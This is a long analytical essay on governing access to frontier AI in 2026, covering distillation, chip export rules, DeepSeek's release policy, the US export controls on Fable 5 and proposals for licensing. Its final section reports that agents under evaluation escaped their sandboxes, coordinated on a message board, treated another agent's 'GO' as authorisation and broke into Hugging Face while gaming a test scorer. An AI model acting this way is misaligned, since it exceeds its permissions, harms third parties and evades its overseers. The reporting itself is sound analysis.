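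The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released the restricted Fable 5 in June, so the lag is two months shorter if counted from the public release than from the announcement.

The public version of the hosted frontier model refuses most of what a criminal wants, so an open-weight model that is six months behind but never refuses could already be more useful to them.

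If the AI Security Institute's range had applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable model would have matched its hacking ability between early August and early November 2026. Tom's Hardware writes that the latest Chinese releases fall short of expectations, especially in cybersecurity. This suggests that defenders have had somewhat longer than the range implied, though the assessment is a journalist's judgment, not a test of the same tasks.

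### Training on a rival's answers

American companies and the US government have been trying to lengthen the lag. The companies have focused on preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch, and it copies some of the stronger model's ability but none of the classifiers around it.

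In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. It told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Several other leading Chinese developers also deny that their progress is due to distillation.

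Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can invent a better architecture and still train on the outputs of another company's model. The number of exchanges measures how much suspicious traffic Anthropic noticed, but not how much any model improved from it. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, because Anthropic holds the traffic records, the Chinese developers hold the training data, and all of them are competitors.

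Providers respond by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning is especially useful for training. These measures may be partly working. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that they had slowed the company's development, but that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If so, one provider's defences mainly shift distillation to other providers, and the overall protection is only as good as that of the least careful company with a strong model.

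### Licences for computing power

The US government is trying to limit the computing power that Chinese developers can use. It has required export licences for shipping Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires operators of data centres outside the United States to get a licence before providing Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100 chips supply. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

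The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. The Information reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

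Chinese developers can use domestic chips, as DeepSeek is doing with Huawei's, but these are much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

Reuters' sources described delays at two companies. Z.AI had planned to release its flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. One source said that better defences against distillation were part of the reason, and that the computing rule could push the release into 2027. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

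These reports are plausible, but they are weak evidence that the restrictions caused a delay. The sources are anonymous, and a company behind schedule has reason to blame somebody else. Z.AI was also attempting a model of about 3 trillion parameters, four times the size of its existing one, and such a project could run late without any interference. The computing rule took effect in the same month the model was due, too late to explain much of the delay. Moonshot hasn't missed a date. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at its usual pace K4 would not arrive until January. The later date is a forecast that depends on how strictly the rule is applied.

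Restrictions may also encourage developers to make their models more efficient. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets the model perform as well as those with 2 to 3 trillion.

Even a successful chip rule would slow only some of the developers that publish weights, because American companies publish them too. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, gets the same score on the Artificial Analysis index as a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series. No chip rule affects models that people have already downloaded.

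### DeepSeek sets conditions

A developer that publishes weights can also withhold some, though DeepSeek seemed unlikely to do so. АиФ, relying on Russian-language accounts of a July 2026 investor meeting, reported that founder Liang Wenfeng said even the company's most powerful models would be open. DeepSeek had also disclosed little about its safety tests. In 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a source who said the company tested its models for such risks, but noted that Chinese companies did not announce the results. When DeepSeek released version 3.2 that December, Transformer found no mention of tests for dangerous abilities in the documentation.

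On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new policy on systemic risk. The company says it still supports open weights but will no longer publish them automatically. It will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models, then assign it one of three levels.

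| Level | The model's ability in that area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model must pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek must analyse its red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee, and must consider a staged release |
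| L3 | At or above the frontier | The analysis must also show a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

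Assessing each area separately prevents a mediocre overall score from hiding a dangerous skill. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will not use an overall benchmark ranking to choose the level. A model that is average at most things but matches the best hosted models at hacking is at L3 for cyberattacks.

DeepSeek also approves hosted use and download separately, so it might offer a model on its website and never publish the weights. Before approving a model for download, it must test the model without the hosted service's safeguards. This is the right test for a model that anyone can run, although a thorough one would also include retraining the model to remove its refusals, as an attacker could.

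DeepSeek looks at what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that deceives them unprompted. This distinction is useful for judging loss of control but matters less for misuse, because someone with the weights can try to train the model to have that tendency.

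A committee of at least seven people, with a chair and two vice-chairs, oversees DeepSeek's policy. Its members come from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but DeepSeek chooses them. The policy only requires the company to record its evidence for a safety margin internally, so the public may not see it. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on a Bulgarian news site. Some judgment is unavoidable, but the people making it work for the company that benefits from the release.

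A model's level also depends on what other models are available, so it can change as they improve. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model in 2027 that hacks as well as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. If American hosted models have improved since then, DeepSeek's model would be at L2, and the company could publish it without meeting the L3 requirement. If another company has already published a stronger model, DeepSeek's model would be at L1 and would not need the committee's approval. This is the "boiling frog" problem again, since a developer that usually trails the frontier by several months may seldom reach L3, however dangerous its models become.

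### Other Chinese developers

DeepSeek's change fits a wider shift in China. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in a nonbinding framework from the country's most influential AI standards body. A third version of the framework, from September 2026, warns that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being shut down.

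Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with a reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. The limit is part of the weights, as with the skills Anthropic held back in Fable 5.2, so it applies to every copy, including those used by defenders. This could make an open-weight release considerably safer if attackers cannot cheaply train the ability back in.

Published evidence about the safety of Chinese models is still scarce. According to the Bulgarian article, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31.

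Keeping DeepSeek's strongest models closed would also do little by itself. Inc. Russia notes that customers who need to run a model on their own computers could still get open ones from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. The lag ends when any capable developer publishes a comparable model, so one company can lengthen it by not publishing only if it would have been the first to publish.

### Nonproliferation or resilience?

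People disagree about whether governments should try to slow the spread of dangerous AI or assume that it will spread and prepare for it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for nonproliferation. States already try to keep fissile material and chemical weapons from terrorists, and they think AI that could help kill huge numbers of people calls for similar treatment. Chips are a natural target for controls because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and frontier training needs a great many. Weights are much easier to copy, so developers would have to guard them closely. By this reasoning, publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be a serious mistake, however useful the model was for other work.

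Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took the opposite side a month later in *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that governments can enforce nonproliferation, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw can affect everyone, and the companies that own those models gain power.

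Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, cannot determine whether it is for an advertising campaign or a scam. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to catch the scam, and they work whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage from attacks and recover from them. Their proposals include better incident reporting and stronger defences in the places where attacks happen.

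Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are preparing for AI that could soon surpass people at nearly everything. If AI does advance that fast, a policy that relies on institutions to adapt could fail even if it would have worked given more time.

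The two approaches can also support each other, since a delay gives people time to build defences. But the record of 2026 suggests that a few extra months help only modestly in software. At the average pace since May, three more months would yield roughly 300 more patches for the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported, a small part of the backlog. Adding people to write and review patches might help more than a longer delay.

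Delay also harms people other than attackers. The November rule restricts legitimate data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. It also protects the commercial lead of American AI companies, which will worry anyone who wants wide access in order to prevent concentrated power.

The case for nonproliferation is stronger in biology, where defenders can't stop a virus with a software patch. But it only supports withholding a narrow set of abilities, not all powerful open-weight models. If developers can remove those abilities so that retraining doesn't restore them, hospitals could still run models privately and academics could still study their weights.

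## Should companies or governments decide who gets access?

Anthropic decided who would receive Mythos Preview, OpenAI decides who may join Daybreak, and a committee of DeepSeek staff decides whether the company publishes its weights. In June 2026, the US government took part of this decision away from the two American companies. It restricted Anthropic's newest models with a directive that took effect immediately, and asked OpenAI to let officials approve its customers one by one. The United States had no licensing law for AI models, so the government relied on an executive order, export controls and persuasion.

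### What companies know, and what they want

A developer knows its model better than any official does. It has the training records, sees what customers ask for, and can start retraining a classifier the day somebody finds a gap, without waiting for a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

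Anthropic has sometimes used this freedom to hold back. It restricted Mythos Preview in April, though no law required it to. In late November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the pause will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. The company also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

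In The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. A company can accept such a delay once and refuse the next time, when its rivals are closer or its investors less patient. Anthropic has more investors to think about since it sold shares to the public in November, in the biggest initial offering in history. Its shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but they had fallen the week before, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution.

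A company also has no public mandate. The people who would suffer most from a bad release may never have been the company's customers, and they cannot vote its managers out. If the company wrongly refuses a hospital a defensive tool, the hospital has nobody else to appeal to. Amodei accepts the general point, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that no one should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".

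### What a licence would add

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues called self-regulation a useful first step that governments would have to back up. They wanted standards for frontier developers, a duty to register and report to a regulator, and a way to enforce both. Licensing was one of the stronger enforcement options they considered. They noted that governments already license air travel, drug manufacturing and banking, where mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

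A licence to release a model might work like this:

1. A law defines which models need a licence, for example by the computing power used in training or by results on tests of dangerous abilities.
2. The developer gives the regulator its risk assessment and access to the model.
3. Independent testers try to get dangerous help from the model, with and without its safeguards.
4. The regulator approves the release, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as restricting the hacking abilities to vetted customers.
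5. The regulator watches what happens afterwards and can suspend the licence.

If a government decides, the developer's commercial interest no longer determines who gets access, and every competitor has to meet the same standard. A cautious company would not lose customers to one that skipped the tests. A licensing law can also require the regulator to give reasons and let a court review them, neither of which happens when a company makes the decision itself.

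One objection to government control is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This could easily happen in AI because the companies have most of the expertise. In its June 2026 account of the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised to supply government testers with staff, computing power, evaluations and tools. It also said it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed their approach. This help is probably useful, because an agency without it might test badly. But a regulator that borrows its tests from one developer may miss whatever that developer missed, and may end up with rules that suit the developer.

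Licensing also delays defenders. Suppose an open-weight model with the same hacking ability will appear four months after the hosted one. If trusted defenders have to wait 30 days for officials to finish a review, they lose a quarter of their head start. Requiring a license only for the public release would avoid most of this delay, because vetted defenders could start work while the review continued.

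Political favouritism is harder to prevent. An official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars can reward a friendly company or punish a critical one, and a company waiting for approval has a reason to avoid criticising the government. Published criteria and deadlines make favouritism easier to spot. The US interventions of June 2026 had few of these protections.

### The voluntary review of 2 June

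President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and security on 21 May, but he called it off hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a version privately on 2 June. BGR describes it as scaled back from the May draft, whereas Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Both can be right if Politico's draft had already been scaled back.

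*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review for what it calls "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The test does not cover biology.

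A developer can ask whether the scheme covers its model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't limit how long the model may then stay with trusted partners before its public release, and OpenAI's customers were soon waiting at that stage.

The order justifies the government's involvement in general terms, saying that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises national security questions that need coordination between agencies. Officials know things that a developer may not, such as which power companies foreign hackers are already probing, and they can combine reports from several developers. The order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help with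 the backlog of repairs. While reviewing access for everyone, the government was also trying to widen it for some defenders. The order asked for ways to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to the section itself. Officials kept their powers under other laws, and the government used one of them ten days later.

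### Fable 5 goes dark

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government applied export controls to both. The directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's location and bank card don't reliably show their citizenship, since a Canadian may live in Seattle or an American in Berlin. Many people also use Claude through an employer or a cloud company. The directive allowed no time to build a passport check, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

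The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had some reason to take this seriously. Amazon sells Claude through its own cloud service, so it was unlikely to invent a problem with the model. A way around the classifiers might also have given anyone the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for vetted partners. If it had, each day of public access would have been a risk, and a temporary stop would have been easier to defend than leaving the model online during a long inquiry.

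Anthropic's tests then made the danger look small. All eight other models it tried could produce the one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. So taking Fable 5 away from foreigners did not deprive an attacker of that ability.

Anthropic made these comparisons itself, and it had an interest in getting its product back on sale. But a government team with access to the same models could have checked the comparisons by running the same requests within a day or two, and the controls lasted 18 days.

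| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users around the world |

Anthropic made three commitments to the government besides retraining its classifier and promising to report jailbreaks and misuse. It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also pay for joint research and work towards a shared voluntary industry standard. Anthropic did not call these commitments conditions for lifting the controls, but it published them on the day the controls were lifted.

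Anthropic avoided attacking the directive and called the outcome "a constructive resolution", but it asked for a "durable, transparent process" in future, written into regulation and applied equally to every frontier developer. A company can plan for a known test with a known deadline. Anthropic had neither in June, even though it had spent weeks helping the government with its voluntary scheme.

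### The law and the right to appeal

Anthropic's account does not name the law behind the directive. The usual basis for controls on commercial technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers. Under its regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule explains how an export control could affect an engineer who never leaves Seattle. (The ordinary rule treats permanent residents like citizens. Anthropic's summary of the directive refers only to foreign nationals.)

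The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a general rule. It did this in August 2022 to restrict the chipmaker Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. A directive that covered two named products and took effect the same day appears to have been issued under similar powers.

It is legally unclear whether those powers cover hosted AI. Anthropic kept the weights on computers under its control and sent users only answers. In 2009, the Commerce Department advised cloud companies that supplying computing power over the internet was not, in itself, subject to its export rules. Officials could argue that a hosted model is different because an answer may contain controlled technical information, such as a working attack. That argument is strongest for answers about hacking and weak for someone using Fable 5 to translate a menu,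 but the directive restricted both.

A company has few ways to challenge such a decision. It can appeal within the Commerce Department, normally within 45 days, but the decision generally stays in force during the appeal. The 2018 law exempts the department's export decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies' actions. A company can still sue on constitutional grounds, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. An appeal would also have put Anthropic in conflict with the officials whose approval it needed.

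Civil-liberties lawyers have challenged export licensing before. In 1995, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, backed a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a student who needed a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The judges objected that officials had too much discretion and that applicants weren't adequately protected against delay. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government loosened its rules before that panel decided it.

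The objections to unlimited discretion apply well to the Fable directive. The free speech comparison is less certain, because Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written, while Anthropic was selling access to a system. A developer who wants to publish weights would be closer to Bernstein, so a law requiring licenses for open-weight releases might face a stronger constitutional challenge than one covering hosted models.

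### What allied countries lost

Anthropic's description of the directive mentions no exception for allies. British and Japanese companies lost access to Fable 5 and were treated the same as companies in China, where Anthropic already did not sell its models. American customers lost access too, but only because Anthropic had no working nationality check to separate them from foreign customers.

The recovery did favour Americans. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for selected US organisations. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls four days later, it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, at home and abroad. Some of the foreign partners protect software that Americans also use. If a flaw in a European router lets an attacker into a bank in Ohio, delaying the manufacturer's access hurts the people the control is meant to protect.

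Nationality is a crude test of whether a user is dangerous, though there are reasons to treat foreign users differently. American police can arrest a criminal in Ohio more easily than one in a country that refuses to extradite, and a foreign intelligence service can hide behind a private company. But a foreign spy can also recruit an American citizen, and most foreign users have no connection to any intelligence service. Trusted access programmes try to check who a customer is and what they do, which addresses the risk more directly.

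The episode also gave allied governments a reason to want models that Washington cannot switch off. They could fund their own models, but that is slow and very expensive. Their companies could download open-weight models, but many of the best come from China. A control intended to keep American AI away from adversaries might therefore push allies towards those adversaries' products. A suspension of less than three weeks probably led few customers to switch by itself, but another one would make the risk harder to ignore.

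### GPT-5.6 Sol and the customer lists

The staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which began with about 20 approved partners, was a softer form of government control. It did much less damage than the Fable suspension because nobody lost a model they already relied on, and the approved partners could work while the government decided.

The arrangement was also harder to challenge, because a company can appeal against an order but has little to appeal against when officials have only asked. By its own terms, the 2 June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The voluntary framework was not due until August, so OpenAI was following a process that officials had not finished designing. Pompilio points readers to an analysis by the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, whose title, "AI Governance by Phone Call", is a fair description of the arrangement.

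OpenAI complied, although Altman did not want the arrangement to last. The company could in principle have refused, but Anthropic had just lost two products on a Friday, and any competitor would have wondered what might happen if it refused.

In July, press reports said the government controlled the lists of customers who could receive new models, which the White House denied. The dispute is partly about what counts as control. Under the June order, developers and officials "collaborate" to choose trusted partners. A company may write the list itself but feel unable to keep a customer that officials dislike, because it will need their goodwill for the broad release. To judge how voluntary the system is, outsiders would need to know how many customers the government objected to, on what grounds, and whether any developer ever kept a customer despite an objection.

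The two cases are also weak evidence of favouritism. Anthropic got a compulsory directive while OpenAI got a request, but Fable 5 was already public, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, and there was an outside report about its safeguards. Still, nobody published rules for judging the two decisions, so suspicion of favouritism would be hard to disprove even if officials acted fairly.

### The European Commission's powers

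The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more formal powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

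A developer does not need the Commission's permission before release, so this is not licensing. If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents and test the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds serious risks, it can tell the developer to reduce them or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

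| Power | When it applies | What officials can do | How a developer can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | The developer offers a model | Examine it for up to 30 days and help choose the first partners | Decline to take part |
| US export controls | Officials see a national security risk | Require permission before foreigners get access, with immediate effect | Appeal within the department, or sue on constitutional grounds |
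| EU AI Act | The Commission suspects a breach or a serious systemic risk | Investigate, require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines | Respond during the procedure, then go to the EU's courts |

The European procedure would have given Anthropic a better chance to show that other models could do the same things. It would also have been slower, which is a disadvantage if a dangerous jailbreak is spreading. A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

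The Act also gives Europeans no right to receive a model. The Commission could remove Fable 5 from the European market, but it could not make Anthropic supply Fable 5 when the US government had forbidden it. A European company that depends on American AI can therefore lose access if either the US government or the EU blocks it.

### Amodei asks for a power to block

Amodei had proposed something closer to licensing just before the Fable directive. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted to go further than Trump's order and make testing compulsory. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the same plan, in which qualified outsiders would do the testing and a government agency could block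 or pull a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, which have to pass inspections before they carry passengers.

Two days later, the government stopped his company's newest models without any such testing. Amodei did not give up the idea. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a US law:

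- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Independent testers and auditors must check them.
- Outside evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit must prevent AI from building its own successors without people involved.
- Developers must keep the pace of progress slow enough for safety work to keep up.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the second principle includes authority for the government to block models it considers unsafe. The Business Times adds that the government could halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. This power goes beyond licensing releases, because a company can use a powerful model internally without selling it. As part of the speed limit, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

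Critics say such rules would protect the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues in the Freedom Bunker article that laws aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. Anthropic already does some of what Amodei wants to require, while a challenger would have to start from scratch. For instance, Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, and it waits 14 days before using its new frontier models for most research on later ones.

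Other parts of the proposal fit this criticism less well. The compulsory wait would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law block stricter state laws, and he wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for a single national standard and immunity for everyone who met it. Whether the law kept newcomers out would depend heavily on its threshold. If it applied only to models near the frontier, a small company could do a great deal before it had to comply.

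Le Pogam's stronger objection is that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, since Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about making officials trustworthy. The Fable suspension partly supports him, because officials used a sweeping power on evidence that, if Anthropic's tests are right, showed almost no added danger. But they already had that power without Amodei's law. Such a law could restrict it by requiring officials to compare a model with others before blocking it, publish their reasons, and justify the block again after a short period. Without such limits, the law would give officials a second way to block a model as they did in June.

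thezvi supports compulsory testing but doubts that it would have much force. The main developers already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too. A law changes little unless somebody decides which results are bad enough to stop a release. thezvi also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's frontier AI law alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that even a cautious developer may give regulators one submission while relying on another for its real decisions. A company less interested in safety could do much worse and still satisfy the paperwork.

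Some legislators think the plan is far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so. Licensing would not satisfy him, because it assumes that some developer could eventually meet the conditions.

Congress may soon have to choose whether companies or governments decide who gets access. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to pursue legislation even though the White House may not welcome it. Amodei's ideas do not yet have many supporters, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic.

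### The commitments of 3 December

The White House has so far preferred agreements with companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that promises internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

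On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
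| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the accord |

The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company breaks its commitments. A company that has no auditor on January 1 will have to explain why, at least to journalists. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord nonbinding, and the companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet in time. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, and none of the four commitments gives an auditor or an official the power to stop a release.

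## Does controlling users protect against harm that no user intends?

Most of the controls described so far, such as vetting and customer lists, are meant to stop people misusing a model. But an AI system can also cause harm that nobody asked for, especially when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task by running programs and using websites. One of the companies' 3 December commitments concerns models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, whoever is using them.

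Suppose a bank's security team passes every check, tells the provider the truth about its purpose, and has permission to test the bank's own payment system. It asks an agent to run the test. The agent gets stuck, finds a supplier's password on a public website and uses it to break into the supplier.

Vetting users reduces this kind of harm a little. A careful organisation may give an agent fewer permissions and stop it sooner than a careless one would, and a shorter customer list means fewer agents at work. But the customers who pass the strictest checks get the models that refuse least, and they use them for hacking, so an agent that strays from its task may do more damage. The earlier formula for added harm leaves out unintended harm, because it gives zero if no user attempts misuse.

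Vetting customers also does nothing about a model that causes harm before it has any customers, as happened in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

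OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, computer environments meant to isolate them, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some tasks may have had no solution, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They used previously unknown flaws in a shared software service to reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for anything that might help.

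METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

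Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack. METR concluded that its main purpose was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but acted on the false assumption that the scorer would also check how they had found them, so the attack did not raise their scores. A system that cheats on a test is less alarming than one that covertly pursues its own goals, the danger that *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes, but the damage to Hugging Face was the same.

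The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One paused to consider whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

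The dates in OpenAI's two accounts show how long the problem had been developing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the hacking evaluation, but advise that it need not stop |
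| 4–5 July | Agents overload the shared software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | The evaluations resume, and agents build a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

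OpenAI's staff had therefore seen parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. The victim announced the break-in before OpenAI noticed anything wrong.

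Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

### Customers had safeguards that the test lacked

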